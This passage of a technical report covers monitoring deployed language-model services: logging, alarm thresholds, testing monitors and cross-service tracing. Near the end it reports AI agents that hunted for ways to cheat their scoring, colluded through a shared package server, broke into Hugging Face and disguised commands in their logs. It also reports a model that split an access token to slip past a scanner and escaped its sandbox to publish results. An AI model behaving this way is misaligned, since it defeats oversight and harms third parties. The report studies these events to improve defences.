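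To prevent this, operators can package the probe, its threshold and a fingerprint of the model's weights together. The monitor compares the fingerprint with that of the loaded model and raises an alert if they differ. The alert doesn't fix the mismatch, and operators still have to retest the probes when a model is updated. If the 300 services used 20 versions of the model, each with three probes and one update a month (all assumed figures), operators would run 60 tests a month.

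#### Services that grow faster than their monitors

When traffic rises, an orchestrator can add pods to a service within minutes, but the number of shared guards may not grow with it. Suppose 100 of the services triple their traffic, raising the total from 3,000 to 5,000 requests a second. If new guard copies take two minutes to load, the existing 30 fall 240,000 requests behind in that time. The services then have to wait or let requests through unchecked.

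Operators can add guards as soon as incoming traffic rises, before the existing ones are overloaded, and keep a few spare copies loaded. The spare copies cost money every hour, and a large enough surge will still exceed their capacity.

Sidecars create a different problem by delaying startup. The model server waits for the sidecar's startup check, so a monitor that needs 30 seconds to load makes every new pod 30 seconds late, just when users need it. Removing the check can again leave pods unmonitored at launch.

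#### Settings that drift apart

Teams change their monitors for sensible reasons. One team raises a threshold after too many false alarms, another turns off a detector during an outage and forgets to turn it back on, and a third stays on an old version because the new one broke a test. After a year, 300 monitors with the same name may work quite differently.

Teams usually keep monitors consistent by storing a central configuration in version control and running a program that compares each monitor with it and corrects or reports any difference. Approved exceptions should have an owner and an end date. This comparison doesn't check whether a setting is right, so a wrong threshold in the central configuration can spread to every monitor. Central control also takes computing resources. According to Istio, its control program needs more processor time as the number of proxies and the rate of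 changes grow, and each proxy needs more memory as its configuration grows. Istio therefore recommends sending each proxy only the settings it needs.

### How much to record

The next table shows one uncompressed copy of the fleet's records. The short entry contains the time, the service, the model and monitor versions, and the verdict. Its size is an assumption.

| Record | Per day | Over six months |
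|---|---|---|
| Short entry for every request (500 bytes) | 130 GB | 24 TB |
| Full text of requests and answers | 720 GB | 132 TB |
| One layer's activations for one request in 1,000 | 1.5 TB | 270 TB |

An organisation that can afford 300 GPUs can also afford to store 132 TB of text, so privacy and the effort of searching the records are better reasons than storage cost to keep less of it.

#### Sampling and rare events

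Keeping one request in 100 at random reduces the text to about 7 GB a day. That is enough to estimate common features, such as the average length of answers or the share of questions about medicine, but it misses most rare events. If a type of attack occurs 20 times, a 1% sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, by the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's test runs. For a 95% chance, the attack would have to occur about 300 times. Random sampling also breaks up conversations. If a user spreads a harmful request over five messages, the chance that a 1% sample contains all five is one in ten billion.

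Operators can avoid the second problem by sampling whole conversations. To capture rare events, they can keep every record that a monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. But they then keep an attack that no monitor flagged only if it falls in the random sample, and these are often the attacks investigators most need to study.

Keeping all the text for a short time lets investigators search it when they learn of a new attack. Seven days of text from the whole fleet takes up about 5 TB. A week may still be too short, since Anthropic took up to three months to notice its incidents.

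#### Removing personal data

Users put names, addresses and medical details into prompts. Before storing the text, a program can remove email addresses and card numbers by matching patterns, and names by using a trained model, but it will miss some personal data. If 10% of requests contain personal data and the program misses it in 5% of those (both assumed figures), about 1.3 million requests a day enter the fleet's records with personal data still in them. The operator therefore still has to restrict access to the records and delete old ones.

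Removing details can also destroy evidence. An investigator may need a patient's age and weight to judge whether a dose was ten times too high, but a strict filter would delete them. One compromise is to store the original text briefly, encrypted and with few people allowed to read it, and keep a reduced version for longer.

Investigators may also need to connect requests from the same person. Replacing each user's name with a code lets them do this without seeing the name. An organisation that holds the key to the codes can still identify the person, so the records usually remain personal data for that organisation.

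### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and some that are built into regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Running a language model does not by itself make a service high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the requirement that these logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring after the system reaches the market and while it is in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the fields to record, so it does not plainly require the full text of every request. An operator who keeps only a sample should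 still be able to explain how the remaining logs serve these purposes.

Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Under the text of Article 19 published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* has nearly the same wording for deployers. An operator who deletes all logs after 30 days would normally have to keep them longer for a high-risk service.

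Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. That could include everything its monitors record if it runs the model on its own nodes, but may include only the logs at its own gateway if it buys answers from a provider. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and report risks and incidents to providers and authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

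Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, the three articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Until those standards appear, operators have to judge for themselves what a sufficient log contains.

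Infrastructure logs may not be enough, even if complete. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles or poor human oversight. For example, if a nurse gives a patient the tenfold dose, the service's log contains the model's answer but not whether the nurse questioned it or a doctor approved it. The paper's argument is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling. Whether or not it is right, none of the five places to attach a monitor would supply the missing information. The hospital's own software would have to record who reviewed the answer and what they decided.

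## How are alarms from many monitors set, tested and joined up?

When real problems are rare, most alarms are false even if every monitor is fairly accurate. The 300 services in the running example handle 259 million requests a day. Suppose one request in a million is a real problem. If the monitors detect 90% of these problems and falsely flag 0.1% of harmless requests, they raise 233 true alarms and about 259,000 false ones a day.

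The share of alarms that are real is

share = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of requests that are real problems, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps p at one in a million and d at 90%, and assumes that a person spends one minute on each alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
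|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 million | 233 | 0.009% | 43,200 |
| 0.1% | 259,000 | 233 | 0.09% | 4,320 |
| 0.01% | 25,900 | 233 | 0.9% | 436 |
| 9 in 10 million | 233 | 233 | 50% | 8 |

For even odds, f must equal d × p, or 9 in 10 million, which is about 1,100 times stricter than 0.1%. The table also overstates how well strict settings work, because raising the threshold usually lowers the detection rate, as it did for SingProbe-Med.

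Codenotary's monitor for AI agents covers more than three million interactions a day on its customers' systems and flags about 7% of them, according to company figures published in 2026 and reported by Techzine. At a minute each, reviewing those roughly 210,000 daily flags would take 3,500 hours, or nearly 440 people working eight-hour shifts. The 7% figure is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it includes heavy token use and unusual retries as well as exposed passwords and attempted prompt injections, and the company does not say how many flags turned out to be real problems.

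An operator can reduce the number of alarms by passing flagged requests to a second monitor. Suppose a guard model rechecks the 259,000 flagged requests, clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the real problems. About 2,600 false alarms and 210 true ones remain, which people can review in 47 hours. But the second monitor may well repeat the first one's mistakes, so the operator has to measure the 99% clearance rate on flagged requests, where it will probably be lower than on ordinary traffic. Grouping related alarms also reduces the work. If one student's coursework on computer viruses triggers 200 alarms, a reviewer can settle them as a single case.

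Alarms that wake someone at night must be much rarer. If staff can tolerate five false pages a day from the whole fleet, the false alarm rate can be no higher than about 2 in 100 million requests. SingProbe's rate of 0.01% for answers is one of the lowest reported earlier, but it is still about 5,000 times too high. Operators should therefore page people only when several signals agree, or for events that almost never happen in normal use.

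### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Most monitors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Operators usually try several thresholds on stored examples and keep the one that works best. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which concerns language models that screen emails for phishing, warns that the false alarm rate in use can then differ considerably from the rate in the test. In its example, a rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails to analysts each day, and a rate of 1.5% sends 750.

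Conformal prediction is a method that limits the false alarm rate without any assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. It works like this:

1. Collect the monitor's scores for n harmless requests that its developers did not use for training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, a, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
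4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and flag any new request that scores higher.

Suppose n is 19 and a is 10%. Then k is 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If a new harmless request comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%.

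Rounding makes the rule slightly stricter than necessary. With 24 scores, k is 23 and the false alarm rate is 2/25, or 8%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses this method to predict when robots will fail, notes that the gap between the actual and target rates is always less than 1/(n + 1).

#### How many harmless scores it takes

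The method needs at least (1 − a)/a harmless scores. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the monitor can stay within the limit only by never raising an alarm. A limit of 0.1% needs 999 scores. A limit of 9 in 10 million needs about 1.11 million, which the fleet produces in about six minutes.

Labelling them is harder. If one request in a million is a real problem, a set of 1.11 million probably contains one. With the minimum number of scores, the threshold is the highest score in the set. If that score belongs to an attack, the monitor will miss every attack that scores the same or lower. People only need to check the few hundred requests with the highest scores, remove any real problems and recalculate the threshold.

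The limit is also only an average over many possible sets of harmless scores, and one particular set can give a worse result. With 999 scores and a limit of 0.1%, the true rate will be more than twice the limit if all 999 happen to fall below the level that 0.2% of harmless requests exceed. The chance of this is

0.998⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven, and the fleet would then raise more than 518,000 false alarms a day. With 99,999 scores, the true rate would typically be within about 10% of the limit. An operator with plenty of traffic should therefore use far more than the minimum.

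#### Whole answers instead of single tokens

A monitor that scores every token can falsely flag a much larger share of answers than of tokens. If it falsely flags 0.1% of tokens, and the tokens' scores are independent, it will flag at least one token in 39% of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are related, so the share would be lower but still far above 0.1%.

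The robot study avoids this problem with a variant called max-conformal prediction, which calculates the threshold from the highest score in each successful run. An operator can do the same with the highest score from each harmless answer, and the limit then applies to whole answers.

#### Thresholds that silence the monitor

A monitor can stay within its limit on false alarms and still be useless. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that read an agent's run in progress and warn if it is likely to fail. With false alarms limited to 10%, 25 of 48 tests of these monitors produced no alerts.

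The monitors sorted situations into a few risk levels, and too many successful agent runs reached the highest one. If 12% of successful runs reach that level, for example, an alarm set there breaks a 10% limit on false alarms, and there is no higher level to use. The best results came from customer-service tasks, where one version detected 84% of failures and falsely flagged 8.8% of successful runs. Another version falsely flagged 11.2%, slightly over the limit. A rounding error in the original code had also caused extra alarms by counting scores equal to the threshold as above it.

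*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors that read activations, cites this result as evidence that a monitor can rank risky runs well without giving useful alerts at a low false alarm rate. Operators comparing monitors should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false alarm rate their staff can handle, because a summary such as F1 doesn't include it.

### A service that runs these statistics

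Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, puts conformal prediction and related checks into six small services on Kubernetes. One performs conformal prediction, and three others check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, look for drift, and compare results between groups of people. The remaining two run the checks in order and store the results. Because the services keep no data between requests, an operator can add copies of each one separately.

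Yang uses conformal prediction to produce sets of possible answers instead of alarms. For a multiple-choice question, the service returns a set of options that should contain the correct one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The formula for k is the same.

The main test used GPT-4o mini's answers to 500 exam questions with four options each. Yang chose 200 questions at random to set the threshold and tested it on the other 300. Over 50 repetitions with a target of 90%, the sets of options contained the correct one 90.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Yang tried six targets, and the average was within 1.4 points of the target each time.

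The guarantee therefore held, but the sets were not very informative. In a single test with a different scoring rule, a 70% target produced sets containing an average of 3.23 of the four options. The model's first choice was right on 76.5% of the questions used to set the threshold, so sets containing only that choice would have met the target.

The system's full sequence of checks took 22 milliseconds on one machine, but the more thorough drift test took about half a second. Yang did not run the services on a real Kubernetes cluster, and predicted the throughput of eight copies by assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of copies. The system covers only models that choose between fixed options, so it would not help much with the free text that the services in the running example write.

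#### What happens when the traffic changes

The guarantee depends on new traffic resembling the traffic used to set the threshold. Suppose scores for harmless traffic follow a normal distribution and 0.1% of them exceed the threshold. If the average score then rises by half a standard deviation, about 0.48% exceed it, and the fleet's false alarms increase from 259,000 to more than 1.2 million a day. If scores fall instead, false alarms decrease, but the threshold may be unnecessarily high and let attacks through.

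Yang tested drift detection and the accuracy of the sets separately, so the paper doesn't show how well the guarantee holds when traffic changes. With suitable settings, the more thorough drift test detected every mild and severe change in artificial data. When nothing had changed, it reported drift in 5% to 8.5% of trials. At those rates, running it once an hour on each of 300 services would raise 360 to 612 false drift alarms a day.

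To limit false alarms to one a day from 7,200 tests, the operator would have to raise alarms only when the p-value (the chance of a difference this large when nothing has changed) is below about 0.00014. Yang's test estimates the p-value by shuffling the old and new data 200 times, so a properly calculated value cannot be below 1/201, or about 0.005. Getting below 0.00014 would take more than 7,000 shuffles, or about 18 seconds at the speed Yang measured.

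A single threshold for the whole fleet can also hide large differences between services. If the overall false alarm rate is 0.1% but one service out of 300 causes all the false alarms, that service's own rate is 30%. This could happen to the one medical service in a fleet of general chat services. To set a separate threshold for that service, the operator needs scores from its own harmless traffic.

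### Testing the monitor itself

#### Running without the power to block

An operator can run a new monitor on real traffic and record what it would have blocked, without letting it block anything. This is often called shadow mode. The operator can see how many alarms the monitor would raise and on which services, and compare its results with the old monitor's.

The lower the false alarm rate an operator wants to confirm, the longer the trial has to be. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless requests, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To be as confident that the rate is below 9 in 10 million, the operator needs 3.3 million harmless requests with no false alarms, or about four days of traffic from one service. Shadow mode provides much less evidence about detection, because at one real problem per million requests,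 a single service would have only three or four problems in those four days.

#### Planted test events

An operator can measure detection by sending requests that the monitor should flag and counting how many it flags. If it flags 90 of 100, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The operator should keep the list of planted requests where the monitor cannot read it and leave those requests out of the scores for harmless traffic. Any tool calls they trigger should go to a dummy system.

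Planted events can also test whether each monitor is still connected, but they must be events that a working monitor always flags. Realistic attacks are unsuitable because healthy monitors miss some of them. If the operator sends one an hour to each of the 300 services, that makes 7,200 a day. A healthy monitor with a 90% detection rate misses three in a row about once in a thousand tries, so roughly seven healthy monitors a day would look broken. A fixed test phrase that every monitor must flag avoids this, because a single miss indicates a fault. For a node agent, the equivalent is a harmless command that the operator runs in the model's container every hour.

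The test should continue until the alarm reaches a person, because a monitor may flag the event correctly while the message goes to someone who has left the company. But planted events cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, so good results don't show how the monitor would handle a new one.

#### Heartbeats

Operators detect stopped monitors by having each monitor send a regular message, called a heartbeat, to a separate machine, which raises an alarm when the messages stop. With one heartbeat a minute and an alarm after three missed ones, a service in the running example handles about 1,800 requests before anyone knows its monitor has stopped.

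If a heartbeat reports only that the process is running, the operator may not notice that the detector is broken. A better heartbeat also reports the number of errors, the versions of the rules and the model, and the number of requests examined since the last heartbeat, which the operator can compare with the gateway's count.

#### After a model update

To retest a monitor after a model update, the operator sends a stored set of harmless prompts through the new version, scores the results, recalculates the threshold and repeats the planted attacks. At ten answers a second, 100,000 harmless prompts take a little under three hours on one copy of the service.

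### Problems that no single monitor can see

Adding up counts from the whole fleet can reveal problems that are too small to notice in one service. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, each service has about 864 flagged requests a day, and chance typically changes that number by about 29. Suppose an attacker spreads requests evenly over all 300 services and the number of flagged requests rises by 3%. Each service has about 26 more flagged requests, which is within its normal variation. Across the fleet, the number rises by about 7,800, while chance would account for only about 500. The daily counts are enough to detect this attack, so the monitors don't have to share any text.

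Other problems develop along a chain of services. Suppose one service reads a prescription, the language model writes instructions for the patient, and a third service sends them. The first service misreads 0.5 mg as 5 mg. The model then correctly explains how to take 5 mg, and the third service delivers the message successfully. Each monitor compares only its own service's input with its output, so only the first could have detected the mistake. To find the cause afterwards, an investigator has to combine the records of all three services.

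#### Trace identifiers

A trace identifier links the records that different services keep about the same request. The gateway assigns this identifier, a long random number, to each incoming request and adds it to the request's header. Every service copies the identifier into its own records and into any requests it sends to other services. Each piece of work done for the original request is called a span. Each span has its own number, the number of the span that caused it, and start and end times.

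For the prescription, the spans could look like this. All of them have the same trace identifier.

| Span | Caused by | Service | Name of the span | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Gateway | request | No alarm |
| 2 | 1 | Prescription reader | execute_tool read_prescription | No alarm |
| 3 | 1 | Language model | chat llm-8b | No alarm |
| 4 | 1 | Messaging | execute_tool send_message | No alarm |

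An investigator who finds the wrong dose in span 4 can follow the trace back to span 2. A monitor for the whole chain could also compare the doses in the stored prescription and the message, which none of the separate monitors can do.

If one service fails to pass on the trace identifier, its later records start a new trace that isn't linked to the original. An operator can detect this by counting traces that don't begin at the gateway. The gateway should also replace any identifier that comes from outside, because an attacker could otherwise give unrelated requests the same one. Records of system calls don't normally include a trace identifier, so an investigator still has to link them by process and time, as AgentSight does.

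#### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary

Records are easier to join if all services use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, metrics and logs, publishes such names as "semantic conventions". According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of the span for a model call should combine the operation and the model, as in `chat llm-8b` in the table. Other conventions cover tool calls, agents and token counts.

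The conventions for generative AI are not stable yet. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* marks them as "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. In version 1.37, for example, the field `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`.

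Renaming a field can silence an alarm. If a rule counts errors for a certain value of `gen_ai.system`, and a team upgrades to software that uses the new name, the rule matches no records, so it counts no errors. To prevent sudden changes, OpenTelemetry asks developers whose tools use version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer a setting that turns on the new ones. A fleet of 300 services may therefore use both sets of names for a long time. The operator can convert all records to one set of names where they are collected, and raise an alarm when a rule that normally matches thousands of records matches none.

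### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is the clearest known example of a problem spread over many separately monitored runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

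On 8 July, OpenAI began a series of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, but some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a software package server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

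The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both are reasons to keep a record that the agent cannot write to, such as a node agent's log of system calls.

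METR's account is detailed but has limits. Its data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

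#### What OpenAI noticed at the time

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- *Late May:* An internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June:* A security tool raised an alarm about network scanning. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
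- *5 July:* Another alarm followed after the package server failed. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and closed the routes they had used. The leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the messages between agents, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- *19 and 20 July:* An alarm about unusual account activity led to a new investigation, about a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which connected the two incidents.

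Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, which is fair. The monitors did raise alarms, but the people who received them judged each one separately, and each had an ordinary explanation. Network scanning is normal in a test of hacking skills, and servers fail for many reasons. The decision on 27 June is also easier to criticise now that the outcome is known.

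Trace identifiers alone would not have connected the agents, because each run had its own trace. But the runs shared a server, so a useful rule would count how many supposedly isolated runs read something that another run had written. That count should be zero, so even a few cases would justify an alarm, and the arithmetic at the start of this section would be much less of a problem. The rule would still take some care to write, because agents installing packages also leave ordinary files on such a server.

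### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

A problem can also be spread over time within one run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a different model from those linked to the Hugging Face break-in. This model works on one task for hours or days, and OpenAI reports that staff paused internal use of it after unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had not revealed.

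In one case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, so the model split the token into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and put them together later. Checking each action separately could find nothing to block, even though the sequence was a clear attempt to get around the scanner. In another case, the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on a public website.

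OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. A pause does much less harm than wrongly blocking a task, so more false alarms are probably acceptable from this kind of monitor than from one that blocks requests outright.

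If the monitor reread everything after each action, it would read about 250 million tokens over a run of 1,000 actions with 500 tokens each. Checking after every 50 actions reduces this to about 5 million, but the model can then take up to 50 actions before the monitor examines them.

OpenAI tested the monitor by repeating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers for either. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some repetitions may not have tested the monitor.

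One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its pod. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no damage. A stricter test would grade such an action by what it would have done if it had succeeded.

Replaying past incidents is still a good way to test a monitor, because the events are real and the operator knows what the monitor should find. Replays cannot measure false alarms, because that requires ordinary sessions. OpenAI says the monitor's first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This monitor follows a single session, so detecting 1,200 agents working together would still require comparing sessions.

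### What practitioners told NIST

The difficulties in these incidents are common, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report by the US standards institute NIST. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and excerpts from the papers by topic.

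Workshop participants described logging across distributed infrastructure as difficult. According to one paper, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all agents at the same instant. Trace identifiers help because they record which event caused another, even if the machines' clocks differ slightly. The evidence for the finding is fairly narrow, since only a small share of the statements and papers dealt with infrastructure.

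Rao and colleagues report that human reviewers may not be able to keep up as systems gain users. Participants asked how to divide the work between human reviewers and models that act as judges, and how to pay for the human review. The report does not estimate how many alarms a reviewer can handle, so operators have to work that out from their own traffic and false alarm rates.

The report also finds a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants often did not know what to measure, or where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. These are the opinions of people with an interest in the subject, and the team worked from notes instead of recordings. The opinions don't show how common each difficulty is. The literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the monitors described here appeared.

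One participant said the plan "for when an anomaly is detected" was unclear. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alarm, knew its source and had to decide whether to stop the test. An operator can settle part of this beforehand by deciding which alarms stop a service automatically and who may restart it.
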